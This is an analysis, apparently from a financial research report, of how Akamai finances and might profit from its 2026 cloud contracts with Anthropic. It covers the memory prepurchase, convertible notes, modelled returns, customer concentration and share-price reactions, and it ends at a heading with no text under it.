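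These servers would have about 17 million cores, well above the earlier estimate of 4.7 million to 9.5 million based on hypothetical rental prices. There could easily be half as many servers, each costing more. Even 68 megawatts is modest compared with the 300 or more at Colossus 1, because CPU servers use far less electricity than GPU servers per dollar spent.

The $5.5 billion excludes rent. Akamai's balance sheet shows future rent as lease liabilities, which rose from $1.57 billion at the end of December to $1.78 billion at the end of June. Under American accounting rules, a company adds a lease to this total only once it can use the space, so the sites for the September contract will mostly add to it later. Akamai will start recording rent on each site before the servers there bring in any revenue.

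### Why Akamai buys memory first

Agents' sandboxes need a lot of memory. At Amazon's allotment of 8 gigabytes per core, a 384-core server needs about 3,070 gigabytes. That memory would cost about $15,000 per server at $5 a gigabyte and about $46,000 at $15, a difference of nearly $1.4 billion across 45,000 servers. These prices are hypothetical, but price swings of this size have become realistic.

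Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory chips. They have shifted production towards the special memory that sits next to AI chips, which leaves less capacity to make memory for ordinary servers and computers. A new factory takes years to build. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter.

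Rising prices are one reason for Akamai to buy early, but perhaps not the main one, because Anthropic might have paid part of the increase under the contract's price-adjustment mechanism if Akamai had waited.

The mechanism does not help if Akamai cannot get memory. Servers cannot run without it, and each month's delay at the full rate would postpone about $138 million of revenue. Delays could also put Akamai in breach of the contract's delivery conditions. By comparison, tying up $1.7 billion for a year would cost $68 million at a 4% annual cost of capital. Buying the memory early therefore looks sensible even if its price stops rising.

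### The agreements with Jabil and Lenovo

Akamai arranged to buy the memory through Jabil, an American company that makes electronics for other companies. The arrangement has five steps:

1. Jabil buys about $1.7 billion of memory.
2. When the memory arrives, Akamai pays for it.
3. Jabil keeps the memory in storage.
4. As Jabil uses the memory, it buys it back from Akamai at cost.
5. If some of the memory is never used, Akamai bears the cost.

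Jabil buys back parts that Akamai has just paid for. Presumably Jabil builds them into servers and includes their cost in the price of the finished machines.

Suppose Akamai pays $1 million for 1,000 memory modules, and Jabil uses 900 of them. Jabil pays Akamai $900,000 for those modules, then includes the same $900,000 in the price of the servers. The two payments cancel out, so Akamai has paid for the memory only once, but much earlier than if it had ordered finished servers. It also loses up to $100,000 on the other 100 modules, depending on what it can sell them for.

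Akamai bears nearly all the risk in this arrangement. If it buys a module for $1,000, it has overpaid by $400 if the market price falls to $600 before Jabil uses the module, and saved $500 if the price rises to $1,500. Jabil does not tie up its own money for long or have to guess how much memory Akamai will need.

Akamai could easily sell unused memory while memory is scarce. But if it has a lot left over, the most likely reason is that Anthropic no longer wants the servers, perhaps because demand for AI has fallen. If demand has fallen, other companies would be cutting their orders too, and the memory would be harder to sell.

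Akamai also has an agreement with Lenovo, one of the world's largest server makers. If Jabil and Lenovo both supply servers, a problem at one would delay only part of the project, though both would still depend on the same few memory makers.

### What Akamai plans to spend

After signing the September contract, Akamai raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by about $1.7 billion, the same amount as the Jabil memory purchase. The increase almost certainly covers that purchase, as Akamai's November forecast shows.

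| Period | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $206m |
| Second quarter | $347m |
| Third quarter | $464m |
| Fourth quarter, forecast | $2,445m to $2,645m |
| Full year, forecast | $3,462m to $3,662m |

The third-quarter figure and the forecasts come from Lincoln, and the earlier figures come from Akamai's second-quarter results. The fourth-quarter forecast includes about $1.7 billion to buy memory and other critical components in advance for Anthropic. If the Jabil purchase were a separate $1.7 billion in the same quarter, the two would cost $3.4 billion, far more than Akamai expects to spend in total.

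Akamai's May forecast of 40% to 42% of revenue came to roughly $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion. Subtracting $1.7 billion from the November forecast leaves $1.76 billion to $1.96 billion, so the rest of the plan has hardly changed.

Akamai expects to spend more than twice as much on equipment and software in the fourth quarter as it earns in revenue. For the whole year, capital expenditure will be about 80% of revenue, compared with 21% in the first half of 2025.

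If the fourth-quarter purchase goes as planned, about $3.8 billion of the $5.5 billion will remain for 2027 and 2028. But Akamai gives a larger total in its quarterly filing, according to EconoTimes. It estimates about $6.8 billion of capital expenditure for "cloud infrastructure arrangements", starting in the fourth quarter of 2026, rising in 2027 and continuing into 2028.

The larger figure, $6.8 billion, may cover all the big contracts of 2026. Akamai's estimate for the September contract is 47% of that contract's value, and $6.8 billion is also 47% of the roughly $14.4 billion customers had committed by then. Subtracting the September estimate and the $800 million to $825 million Akamai expected to spend on the May contract leaves about $500 million for roughly $1 billion of smaller contracts, which is a believable proportion.

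The dates fit less well, because Akamai had planned to spend heavily on the May contract starting in July, not October. The $6.8 billion may cover only the September contract, whose cost would then have risen by nearly a quarter. The matching percentages make it more likely that the figure covers both contracts, but if it doesn't, Akamai will need several hundred million dollars more than the calculation below allows for.

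### The notes Akamai sold in May

At the end of March, Akamai had about $1.7 billion in cash and securities and a $1 billion line of credit, according to VectorShift. Three months later, its cash and securities had grown to $4.616 billion. About $1.26 billion of that was in securities that mature in more than a year, which Akamai can sell earlier if it needs the money.

Nearly all of the increase came from convertible notes. On May 18, 11 days after announcing the $1.8 billion contract, Akamai said it planned to sell $1.3 billion of notes due in 2030 and $1.3 billion due in 2032, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It then increased each series to $1.5 billion and received $3.45 billion after costs, so the banks handling the sale must have bought extra notes.

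The notes pay no interest. Investors accept this because they can profit if Akamai's shares rise. For example, a $1,000 note with a conversion price of $200 can be converted into five shares. If the shares are at $150 when the note matures, the investor takes the $1,000 back. If they are at $260, the five shares are worth $1,300, so the investor converts.

That extra $300 would come at the expense of Akamai's other shareholders, so Akamai bought a note hedge, under which banks pay the company the extra value if investors convert. To reduce the hedge's cost, Akamai sold the banks warrants, separate from Anthropic's, with a higher exercise price. If that price were $280 in this example, other shareholders would lose out only if the stock rose above $280.

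Akamai paid $894 million for the hedges and received $657 million for the warrants, a net cost of $237 million. That is almost 7% of what it raised, or roughly 1.4% a year over the four to six years until the notes mature.

After the cost of the hedges, the sale brought in about $3.2 billion. Without it, Akamai would have had about $1.4 billion at the end of June, less than the price of the memory alone. The money also earns interest until Akamai spends it. In the second quarter, Akamai received $31.7 million from its cash and securities and recorded $9.1 million in interest expense on its debt.

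### The debt limit

Akamai's line of credit limits the company's leverage ratio, which is its debt divided by its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. On the day it announced the note sale, Akamai got its lenders to raise the limit to 4.75 for the four-quarter periods ending on June 30 and September 30, 2026.

Akamai's convertible notes totaled $7.56 billion on the June balance sheet. Adjusted earnings of this kind were $416 million in the second quarter, or about $1.66 billion a year, so the ratio of debt to earnings was around 4.5. The credit agreement may define debt or earnings somewhat differently, but a limit much below 4.75 would probably have been a problem.

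The November notes would raise the same ratio to nearly 5.9 until earnings grow. The ratio would be far lower if the agreement subtracts Akamai's cash from its debt. Otherwise, Akamai would need another change to the limit to be sure it could use the $1 billion credit line. The credit line is therefore better treated as a reserve than as part of the plan.

### Share repurchases

Akamai's operations brought in $639 million in cash in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, it spent $616 million buying back its own shares and $418 million on equipment and software, so its operations were already producing too little cash to cover both before the large payments for Anthropic began.

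The repurchases reduced the number of shares outstanding surprisingly little. Akamai reported in its quarterly filing for June that its holdings of repurchased shares rose by 4.8 million in the first half, but shares outstanding fell by only 1.1 million. Over the same period it issued 3.7 million new shares, mainly as employee pay, which offset more than three-quarters of the repurchases.

Akamai could save a lot of money by stopping its share repurchases, which it has no obligation to continue. But if it stopped and kept paying employees in shares at the same rate, the share count would rise by about 5% a year. At the end of March, Akamai had board approval for about $975 million of repurchases, of which about $565 million remained after the second quarter's purchases.

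### Borrowing again in November

In November, management said it would use mainly existing cash and cash from operations to pay for the expansion through 2028 and deal with notes due in 2027, Lincoln reported. Management said it might also raise new financing. By November 9, four days after the results, Akamai had proposed another $2.2 billion of convertible notes.

Half of the new notes mature on November 15, 2028, and the other half three years later. The banks could buy up to $150 million more of each series, which would bring the total to $2.5 billion. Akamai said it would use the money to pay for cloud equipment and repay part of the $1.15 billion of older notes due on September 1, 2027.

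The new notes pay 1% interest (Seyfferth, 2026, *Akamai nimmt 2,2 Mrd. Dollar Wandelanleihen auf*), which is only $22 million a year. Investors had asked for no interest in May, but by November Akamai had more debt and a much larger project to finance. Interest rates and conversion terms can also change between sales, so the extra 1% is only weak evidence that investors had become more worried.

The notes due in 2028 have a short term for such a long project. Akamai will have to repay or refinance the $1.1 billion just as the last servers come into use.

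### Is there enough money?

The table compares what Akamai has and can expect with what it must pay from July 2026 to the end of 2028. It assumes that operations keep producing cash at the rate of the first half of 2026, that the November hedges cost the same proportion as those in May, and that spending on the rest of the business stays at about $220 million a quarter, its level in the first half of 2025.

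| Sources | $bn | Uses | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities on June 30, 2026 | 4.62 | Equipment for the large cloud contracts | 6.80 |
| November notes, after costs | 2.02 | Capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 | 0.46 |
| Cash from operations | 3.19 | Other capital expenditure, to the end of 2028 | 1.98 |
| | | Notes due in September 2027 | 1.15 |
| | | Notes due in November 2028 | 1.10 |
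| Total | 9.83 | Total | 11.49 |

The gap is about $1.66 billion. It would have been about $2.6 billion without the November sale. The sale narrows the gap by less than $1 billion because half of the notes come due within the period.

On these assumptions, Akamai would have about $4.3 billion at the end of 2026. If it then did two-thirds of the remaining cloud spending in 2027, it would finish that year with about $0.5 billion. Money would be tight at that point because Anthropic's payments under the September contract will barely have begun.

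The assumption about cash from operations is deliberately cautious, since the new contracts should bring in money before the end of 2028. Akamai expects total revenue to grow by 17% to 22% in 2027, before currency effects, and to exceed $7 billion in 2028. That would bring in roughly $3.4 billion more over the two years than if revenue stayed at its 2026 level. Akamai would close the gap if it kept about half of that as cash. This seems achievable because the table already includes the cost of buying the servers, and renting them out costs much less.

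It leaves little to spare, though. The table excludes share repurchases, which would cost another $3.1 billion if they continued at the pace of early 2026. It also excludes any cash Akamai wants to keep in reserve and the tax Akamai pays when employees receive shares, which was $150 million in the first half of 2026. If the Anthropic service started six months late, much of the extra revenue would move into 2029, but the notes would still be due in November 2028.

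Akamai's June balance sheet lists another $1.7 billion of older convertible notes as short-term debt. These are probably the notes Akamai sold in 2025, which raised almost exactly that amount. They mature in 2033, but holders can convert them early when the share price is high enough, and Akamai would then normally have to pay the original amount in cash. Holders seldom convert early, because they can usually get more by selling the notes to another investor.

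Akamai can therefore probably finish the project without a crisis if it buys back fewer shares and can still borrow in 2027 or 2028. McGowan said Akamai plans to have capacity for further deals worth several hundred million dollars each, but it has not planned for more multibillion-dollar ones. If Anthropic ordered another $3 billion of computing, the equipment would cost about $1.4 billion at the same ratio as before, and Akamai would probably have to borrow most of that.

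## What could the contract earn, and how far does Akamai now depend on Anthropic?

The September contract could earn Akamai a pre-tax return of about 13% a year on its equipment spending, if running costs stay close to management's forecast. Once the service is fully running, Anthropic would provide about 30% of Akamai's revenue, whereas no customer provided as much as 10% from 2023 to 2025.

### A simple model of the return

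Anthropic's $11.6 billion comes to about $1.66 billion a year for seven years. The equipment should cost about $5.5 billion, or $0.79 billion a year over the same period. Akamai also has to pay for space, power, repairs and staff, and its return depends heavily on how much of the revenue goes to these running costs.

The table compares two hypothetical levels of running costs. It assumes that Akamai buys all the equipment at the start, that Anthropic pays the same amount at the end of each year, and that the machines are worth nothing after seven years. It leaves out tax and interest.

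| | Running costs take 25% of revenue | Running costs take 40% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left each year | $1.24bn | $0.99bn |
| Time to recover the $5.5bn | 4.4 years | 5.5 years |
| Surplus after seven years | $3.2bn | $1.5bn |
| Yearly return | 13% | 6% |
| Yearly return if service starts a year late | 10% | 5% |

A 13% return means the contract does as well as a savings account paying 13% interest. If Akamai deposited $5.5 billion in such an account and withdrew $1.24 billion at the end of each year, the seventh withdrawal would empty it.

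Anthropic will probably pay throughout the year, which would raise the return. But Akamai has to buy equipment before the service starts, which lowers the return. The two effects cancel out if Akamai buys the equipment six months ahead on average. It is buying the memory about a year ahead, so the model may slightly overstate the return.

With a one-year delay, Anthropic would still pay for seven full years, but each payment would arrive a year later. Akamai might also have to pay rent on space it wasn't yet using. If that cost $200 million, the 10% return would fall to about 9%.

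Other changes matter about as much. If the equipment cost 10% more than planned and Anthropic paid none of the increase, the return would fall from 13% to 10%. Counting the first part of Anthropic's warrant as a cost of $168 million would lower the return to 12%. If Akamai could sell the old machines for a tenth of what they cost, the return would rise to about 14%.

Whether 13% is enough depends on the return Akamai's investors require. If shareholders and lenders together require 9% a year and running costs are 25% of revenue, the contract is worth about $750 million more than it costs, in today's money. If running costs are 40% of revenue, it is worth about $500 million less than it costs.

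### How the model compares with management's figures

Lincoln reported that in November, management estimated an adjusted EBITDA margin of about 75% on all the cloud contracts signed in 2026, once they are fully running. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation (the cost of equipment spread over the years it is used) and items such as employees' pay in shares. A 75% margin therefore implies running costs of about 25% of revenue.

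That seems plausible for the September contract. Judging by the cost of the equipment, the servers would draw roughly 68 megawatts. At a hypothetical $200 a month per kilowatt, space and power would cost about $163 million a year. Running costs of 25% would be $414 million a year, leaving about $250 million for staff, repairs and network links.

Management also expects an operating margin of about 30% after depreciation. In the model, depreciation is 47% of revenue, so running costs of 25% of revenue would leave a margin of 28%, while running costs of 40% would leave 13%.

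The gap between 75% and 30% also helps explain Akamai's $6.8 billion estimate for cloud equipment. All the contracts together should bring in $2.2 billion a year, and 45% of that is about $990 million. Spreading $6.8 billion over seven years gives a similar figure, $971 million a year, which supports the view that the estimate covers all the large contracts. If the September contract alone needed $6.8 billion of equipment, its return would be about 7%.

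Management estimates the whole group's return at about 13% a year after tax, whereas the model's 13% is before tax. At the 19% tax rate Akamai uses for its adjusted results, the model's return would fall to about 11% if Akamai deducted the equipment's cost evenly over seven years. But American tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. If Akamai had enough taxable profit to do that, the tax saving would come early enough to keep the return at 13%. Akamai probably doesn't have enough, so the model's after-tax return would be between 11% and 13%.

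Management's figure is a little higher than the model's. The difference is plausible because management's figure covers several contracts, and some of the smaller ones may earn more. McGowan said returns on other large deals Akamai was negotiating were often significantly higher, because those customers wanted less capacity or shorter terms than Anthropic did.

Management also gave a figure of 15% for the average annual return on invested capital, which is yearly after-tax profit divided by the money tied up in the business. At a 30% margin, the September contract would earn about $400 million a year after tax. That is 7% of the equipment's original $5.5 billion value, but 15% of its average value as it depreciates to zero. Management probably used the average value. The 15% is a reasonable accounting measure, but it doesn't mean Akamai earns 15% a year on everything it spends.

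### What has happened to profit so far

Akamai's revenue was higher in the second and third quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, but its profit was lower.

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,043m | $1,100m | $1,055m | $1,122m |
| Adjusted operating margin | 30% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Net income per share | $0.71 | $0.52 | $0.97 | $0.77 |
| Adjusted net income per share | About $1.73 | $1.59 | $1.86 | $1.77 |

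The second-quarter figures come from Akamai. For the third quarter, the 2025 margin comes from AlphaStreet and the 2026 net income from dpa-AFX's *Akamai Technologies Inc Profit Drops In Q3* (2026).

Akamai's detailed accounts for the second quarter suggest that the cloud expansion was only part of the cause of its lower earnings. Management has blamed the expansion, and VectorShift's summary of the first quarter attributed a 5% fall in adjusted earnings per share to the cost of investing in CIS.

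Revenue rose 5% that quarter. The cost of running the network, including data-centre space, power, bandwidth and staff but excluding depreciation and share-based pay, rose about 16%. Spending on research, sales and administration, also excluding share-based pay, rose about 13%. Each increase accounts for roughly half of the five-point fall in the adjusted margin.

Most of the extra network cost probably comes from the cloud expansion, because Akamai starts paying for space before customers start paying for machines. The rest is harder to attribute, because some of the new engineers and salespeople must work on cloud products, but Akamai has also been expanding its security business.

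Lower delivery prices reduced profit too. In its quarterly report for the first three months of 2026, Akamai attributed the decline in delivery revenue to lower prices in renewed contracts, according to BTW Media. A price cut reduces profit by nearly as much as revenue, because Akamai still has to carry the same traffic. Revenue from delivery and other cloud applications was $24 million lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. If price cuts caused the whole decline, they reduced profit by nearly $24 million.

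Without the adjustments, second-quarter operating profit fell from $151 million to $80 million. Almost half of that drop came from a $34 million rise in stock-based pay, which is not directly related to buying servers. Net income fell less, from $104 million to $79 million, partly because Akamai earned more interest on the money it had borrowed in May.

The cost of the new servers had barely begun to affect profit. Depreciation of network equipment was $85 million in the second quarter, up only $3 million from a year earlier. The equipment for the September contract would add about $196 million a quarter, more than tripling that depreciation.

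### Free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it pays for equipment and software. When a company is building heavily, free cash flow usually falls before profit does.

Akamai's free cash flow was about $100 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $235 million a year earlier. More than half of the drop came from customers' unpaid bills, which grew by $78 million, compared with $7 million in the earlier quarter. Akamai should collect much of that money later. The cloud expansion explains little of the drop, because Akamai paid about $225 million for equipment and software in each quarter.

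Second-quarter free cash flow also looks better than it should. Akamai recorded $347 million of capital expenditure but paid only $226 million in cash, mainly because it had not yet paid for some of the equipment. If it had paid the full $347 million that quarter, free cash flow would have been about −$20 million.

Capital expenditure then rose to $464 million in the third quarter. If operations brought in as much cash as in the second quarter, and Akamai paid for all its purchases promptly, free cash flow was about −$138 million. For the whole year, the same approach gives a shortfall of roughly $2.2 to $2.4 billion, mostly because of the memory and other components Akamai planned to buy in the fourth quarter.

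### When margins could recover

McGowan expects the adjusted operating margin to be lowest in the first half of 2027, about one percentage point below its level in late 2026, as rent on new sites comes due. He told analysts in August that a large deal usually becomes fully profitable within one quarter after deployment, according to StockStory's *Akamai’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). The September contract could reduce margins for longer if its data centres open one after another through 2028.

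Lease accounting will also take one or two percentage points off the margin in 2027 without using any cash. A company generally records rent evenly over the lease, even if the payments rise. If it pays $1 million in the first year of a two-year lease and $3 million in the second, it records $2 million in each, so the recorded cost is higher than the payment at first.

Even when all the new contracts are running, Akamai may not return to the 31% margin it had in the third quarter of 2025. A 30% margin on $2.2 billion of new revenue, combined with 25% on the existing business, gives about 27% overall. The existing business could earn a higher margin once it no longer carries the early costs of new sites, but some of the new contracts could earn less than 30%, as VectorShift noted in May.

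### How large a customer will Anthropic be?

At full pace, the September contract would bring in about $1.66 billion a year and the May contract about $257 million, for a total of $1.91 billion. Akamai forecasts total revenue of about $4.45 billion for 2026. The table adds revenue from the new contracts to that figure, with everything else unchanged.

| Measure | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|
| Cloud commitments signed in 2026 | 93% |
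| CIS revenue | About 73% |
| Adjusted operating profit | About 34% |
| Total revenue | About 30% |
| Total revenue if Anthropic also orders the further $9bn | About 42% |

The profit estimate uses a 30% margin for the new contracts and 25% for everything else. If the May customer is not Anthropic, the September contract alone would still provide about 27% of total revenue.

Anthropic's share of Akamai's revenue will be lower if the rest of the business grows. Management expects revenue to exceed $7 billion in 2028. A payment of $1.91 billion from Anthropic would be 27% of $7 billion, but Anthropic will probably pay less than that in 2028 because Akamai will still be adding machines.

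In March 2026, Akamai's rented computing was bringing in about $400 million a year from "hundreds" of customers, and management stressed that the business did not depend on a few very large deals, MarketBeat reported. Anthropic alone could soon pay almost five times that $400 million a year.

The dependence also weakens Akamai's bargaining position. The two contracts would provide 30% of Akamai's revenue but cost Anthropic only about 2.4% of its annualized revenue in October 2026. If Anthropic asked for better terms in return for renewing, Akamai would have much more to lose from failing to agree than Anthropic would.

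### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results on November 2. The main figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6bn |
| Cash from operations, first nine months | $6.6bn |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6bn |
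| Purchase and lease commitments due within 12 months | $69.8bn |
| All purchase and lease commitments | $895.4bn |

Anthropic can easily afford its payments to Akamai today. Its cash, investments and available credit would cover all its commitments for the following 12 months twice over, even if it earned nothing. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025, and Sacra estimates that it had reached an annualized $80 billion by the end of October 2026.

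Most of Anthropic's losses are not cash losses. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. When a company becomes more valuable, its convertible notes do too, and the company may have to record the increase as a loss even though it doesn't pay anyone that money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a net loss of almost $42 billion for 2025. That loss was probably of much the same kind, since Anthropic spent only $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025.

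The operating result is more useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay its suppliers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed lower margins mainly on $5 billion of computing rented for short periods at higher prices. Those higher prices help explain why it would sign a seven-year contract with Akamai.

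Anthropic's commitments become harder to meet after the first 12 months. It expects about $447.5 billion of them to fall due before 2031. Excluding the first 12 months, the average is about $116 billion a year, well above its annualized revenue in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the stated total.

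Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, or keep raising money, to pay for everything it has ordered. With revenue of $80 billion a year, it couldn't cover the average payment for long, even if it had no other costs. Growth of 50% would bring revenue to $120 billion, just above that average, leaving little for staff and other bills. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, so 50% growth is well within reach, but the quarterly rate was down from 144% in the quarter before.

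Akamai's service starts in late 2027, just as these larger payments begin, and its contract runs until at least late 2034. Anthropic's cash in 2026 therefore gives Akamai only limited protection. Anthropic's revenue in the 2030s matters more, and nobody can forecast that with much confidence.

Akamai's two contracts make up only about 1.5% of Anthropic's commitments, which somewhat protects them from cuts. Google's hosting agreement alone is worth at least $121.3 billion, so if money became tight, Anthropic could save far more by renegotiating with its largest suppliers. It would also still need CPUs for its agents.

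But Anthropic could fail to pay even a small bill. If it went bankrupt, American law would let it abandon contracts it no longer wanted. Akamai could claim damages, but it would probably have to share whatever money was left with other unsecured creditors.

### What Akamai could do with the machines

Akamai could lose the contract through a serious failure of its own or because Anthropic could not pay. Assuming running costs of 25%, Akamai would still have $3.0 billion of the equipment's cost to recover if this happened after two years of service, $1.8 billion after three and $0.5 billion after four.

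CPU servers are easier to reuse than most AI equipment. Akamai could rent them to other customers, use some for its own delivery and security services, or sell them. Its GPU capacity was sold out in August, according to StockStory. That shows strong demand for computing, but it is weak evidence of how many companies would want this many CPUs.

Akamai would need a long time to find enough customers to replace the September contract's $1.66 billion. Its CIS revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $28 million higher than a year earlier, equivalent to adding about $112 million a year. At that pace, replacing the contract's revenue would take about 15 years. If CIS revenue instead kept growing 34% a year, it would still take more than five years, and the machines would be old by then.

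Akamai could rent out the machines faster by cutting prices, but the running costs would stay much the same. Suppose Anthropic left after three years and Akamai immediately rented all the machines to others at half the price. Annual revenue would fall from $1.66 billion to $0.83 billion while running costs stayed at $0.41 billion, so the cash left over would fall by two-thirds. Over the remaining four years, Akamai would recover nearly all of the $1.8 billion but earn almost no return on the project.

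### How much other customers help

Akamai's other large cloud contracts are too small to offset its dependence on Anthropic. Those signed in 2026 would bring in roughly $290 million a year at full pace. For Anthropic's share of total revenue to fall to 20%, Akamai's other customers would have to pay about $7.7 billion a year. Even with the $290 million included, Akamai would need another $2.9 billion a year from them, equal to about 19 contracts the size of the robotics one.

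A fall in AI spending would probably hurt the robotics company and the customer renting the GPU cluster as well as Anthropic, so adding more AI companies reduces Akamai's risk less than adding the same number of customers in unrelated industries would.

Security customers give Akamai better protection if AI companies stop growing, because banks and shops will still need to defend against attacks. These customers pay Akamai about $2.5 billion a year, and MarketBeat reported that Akamai adds roughly $200 million to $250 million of new security revenue each year.

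These older businesses could probably keep Akamai going without Anthropic, but they could not quickly absorb a large loss on the equipment. In the first half of 2026, Akamai's operations generated about $1.3 billion in cash at an annual rate. Ordinary spending on equipment and software takes about $0.9 billion of that, leaving $0.4 billion. If Anthropic left after three years and none of the machines could be reused, Akamai would need more than four years of that remaining cash to cover the $1.8 billion, before repaying any debt.

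## How did investors react?

Akamai's shares rose 27% in a day after the $1.8 billion contract in May, and about 14% after the $11.6 billion contract in September. By early November they had lost both gains and were trading below $80. On December 4 they stood at $101.44, still lower than before the May announcement.

### The share price in 2026

| Date | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | About $85 | |
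| May 7 | About $115 | Last close before the $1.8bn contract |
| May 8 | About $146 | First close after it |
| Later in May | $161.14 | Highest price of the year to September |
| June 4 | $158.98 | |
| August 6 | About $119 | Last close before the second-quarter results |
| August 7 | $110.50 | First close after them |
| September 23 | About $118 | |
| September 24 | $110.40 | Last close before the $11.6bn contract |
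| September 25 | $125.62 | Average price of an executive's share sale that day |
| November 4 | $85.93 | |
| November 5 | $77.84 | Last close before the third-quarter results |
| November 6 | $83.09 | First close after them |
| November 9 | $80.29 | Akamai had proposed $2.2bn of new notes |
| December 4 | $101.44 | Price before the US market opened |

The two prices for early May are estimates that assume the 27% rise added roughly $4.5 billion to Akamai's market value, the total value of its shares. The June price comes from FinancialContent's *Akamai Technologies (Nasdaq:AKAM) Stock Quote*, and the August 7 close and the May high come from StockStory's *Why Akamai (AKAM) Shares Are Trading Lower Today* (2026).

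Reports put the May rise at 26% to 28%, probably because they measured it at different times. The rise of more than 26% that Riley mentioned was in after-hours trading on May 7. The Next Web reported a 27% rise for all of May 8.

The Next Web's headline called May 8 Akamai's best day in 22 years, but the article called the rise the largest in the company's 28-year history. The headline is almost certainly right. Akamai's shares rose from an offer price of $26 to about $145 on their first day of trading, in October 1999. In 2002 they fell below $1, at which point a rise of a few cents was a large percentage gain. The specific figure of 22 years also suggests that someone had found a bigger rise in 2004.

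### Why the shares fell between May and September

Akamai's shares fell by about $49 between June 4 and September 24, to below their price before the May contract. About $40 of the drop came before the second-quarter results on August 6, and the cause of that part is unclear. Akamai's sale of $3 billion of convertible notes in May does not seem to be responsible, because the shares were still close to their high more than two weeks after Akamai announced it.

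Akamai's shares fell 7.4% the day after it reported its results in August. Revenue was slightly better than analysts expected, but StockStory reported that investors were more worried about profit. Akamai's operating margin before adjustments had halved in a year, to 7.3%. The company also lowered its profit forecast for the year, and its revenue forecast for the third quarter was 1.4% below analysts' estimates.

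Akamai announced its robotics contract, worth more than $600 million, along with those results, but its market value still fell by about $1.3 billion. The large new cloud contract was not enough to make up for weaker profit.

The shares were even lower in early September. On September 4, Citigroup cut its target price, its estimate of what the shares should be worth in about a year, from $160 to $122. *Citigroup Issues Pessimistic Forecast for Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Stock Price* (Williams, 2026) reported that the new target was about 16% above the market price, which implies a share price of around $105.

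Akamai's shares then recovered to about $118 and dropped 6.8% on September 24. Akamai announced the Anthropic contract after the market closed that day, so the news can't have caused the drop. The shares rose 22% in late trading, according to KSL.

### Market value and contract size

In late trading on September 24, the rise in Akamai's share price added about $3.5 billion to its market value, based on about 144 million shares. The gain shrank overnight. *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal* (Moadel, 2026) put the shares at $127.49 the next morning. *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) EVP Sells $882,103.64 in Stock* (Sanders, 2026) reported that an Akamai executive sold shares later that day at an average of $125.62. The table uses that average for September.

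| | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | $1.8bn | $11.6bn |
| Change in share price | +27% | +14% |
| Market value added | About $4.5bn | About $2.2bn |
| Market value added per $1 of contract | $2.50 | $0.19 |
| Estimated value of the contract to investors | About $0.16bn | About $0.75bn |

The last row gives each contract's value after costs, in today's money, assuming running costs take 25% of revenue and investors require a 9% annual return. For the May contract, Akamai would keep about $193 million a year after running costs for seven years, which is worth about $970 million today. Subtracting a little over $800 million for equipment leaves roughly $160 million.

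The May rise was therefore about 28 times what the contract was worth. Even if the servers had cost nothing to buy or run, $1.8 billion of revenue could not have justified a $4.5 billion gain, so investors must have been paying for something else as well.

### Why the smaller contract moved the price more

A share price already includes what investors expect, so it moves mainly when news surprises them. Suppose a contract would be worth $1 billion to a company's shareholders. If investors think it has a 10% chance of being signed, the company's market value already includes about $100 million for it, and signing adds the other $900 million. If they think the chance is 80%, signing adds only $200 million.

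The May contract was a big surprise because Akamai had never sold computing on that scale. By September, investors knew that a leading AI company was willing to buy from Akamai and that Akamai was negotiating with others. They may not have expected $11.6 billion, but the share price probably already reflected some of the value of a second large deal.

The May contract also changed what investors expected from later deals. According to The Next Web, Leighton told CNBC that the contract validated Akamai's "different approach" and that the company had a strong pipeline of customers with large cloud needs. But to justify the whole rise, Akamai would have needed about 28 contracts as valuable as the May one, or around $50 billion of business on similar terms. Customers had committed about $14.4 billion by the end of September.

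Investors may instead have decided that the whole company was worth more. In May, Akamai forecast adjusted earnings of $6.40 to $7.15 per share for 2026. At $115, the shares cost 17 times the middle of that range, and at $146 they cost almost 22 times. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for a company they expect to grow quickly. Most of the profits they were paying more for came from security and delivery, which the contract did not change. Such a gain can disappear if investors lose confidence in the growth, even if the customer pays every bill.

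Akamai's stronger growth forecasts on May 7 were also good news for investors. The September contract came with heavy equipment spending and a warrant for Anthropic, both of which reduced the contract's value to existing shareholders.

### How much one day's move can show

The September rise was almost certainly a response to the contract. Moadel reported that two other cloud companies, CoreWeave and Cloudflare, gained about 1% that morning, and a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 0.3%. It is much less certain that the size of the rise was a good estimate of the contract's value.

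At $125.62 a share, Akamai's market value was about $2.2 billion higher than at the close on September 24. It was only about $1 billion higher than at the previous day's close, because part of the rise made up for the 6.8% drop on September 24.

Akamai's shares also often move sharply for reasons unrelated to its contracts. StockStory's *Akamai (AKAM) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* (2026) counted 25 moves of more than 5% in a year. Four days before the September rise, the shares gained 11.4% as bond yields fell and tensions between the United States and China eased. That gain probably added around $1.7 billion to Akamai's market value, nearly as much as the value of the largest contract in its history.

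### The November results

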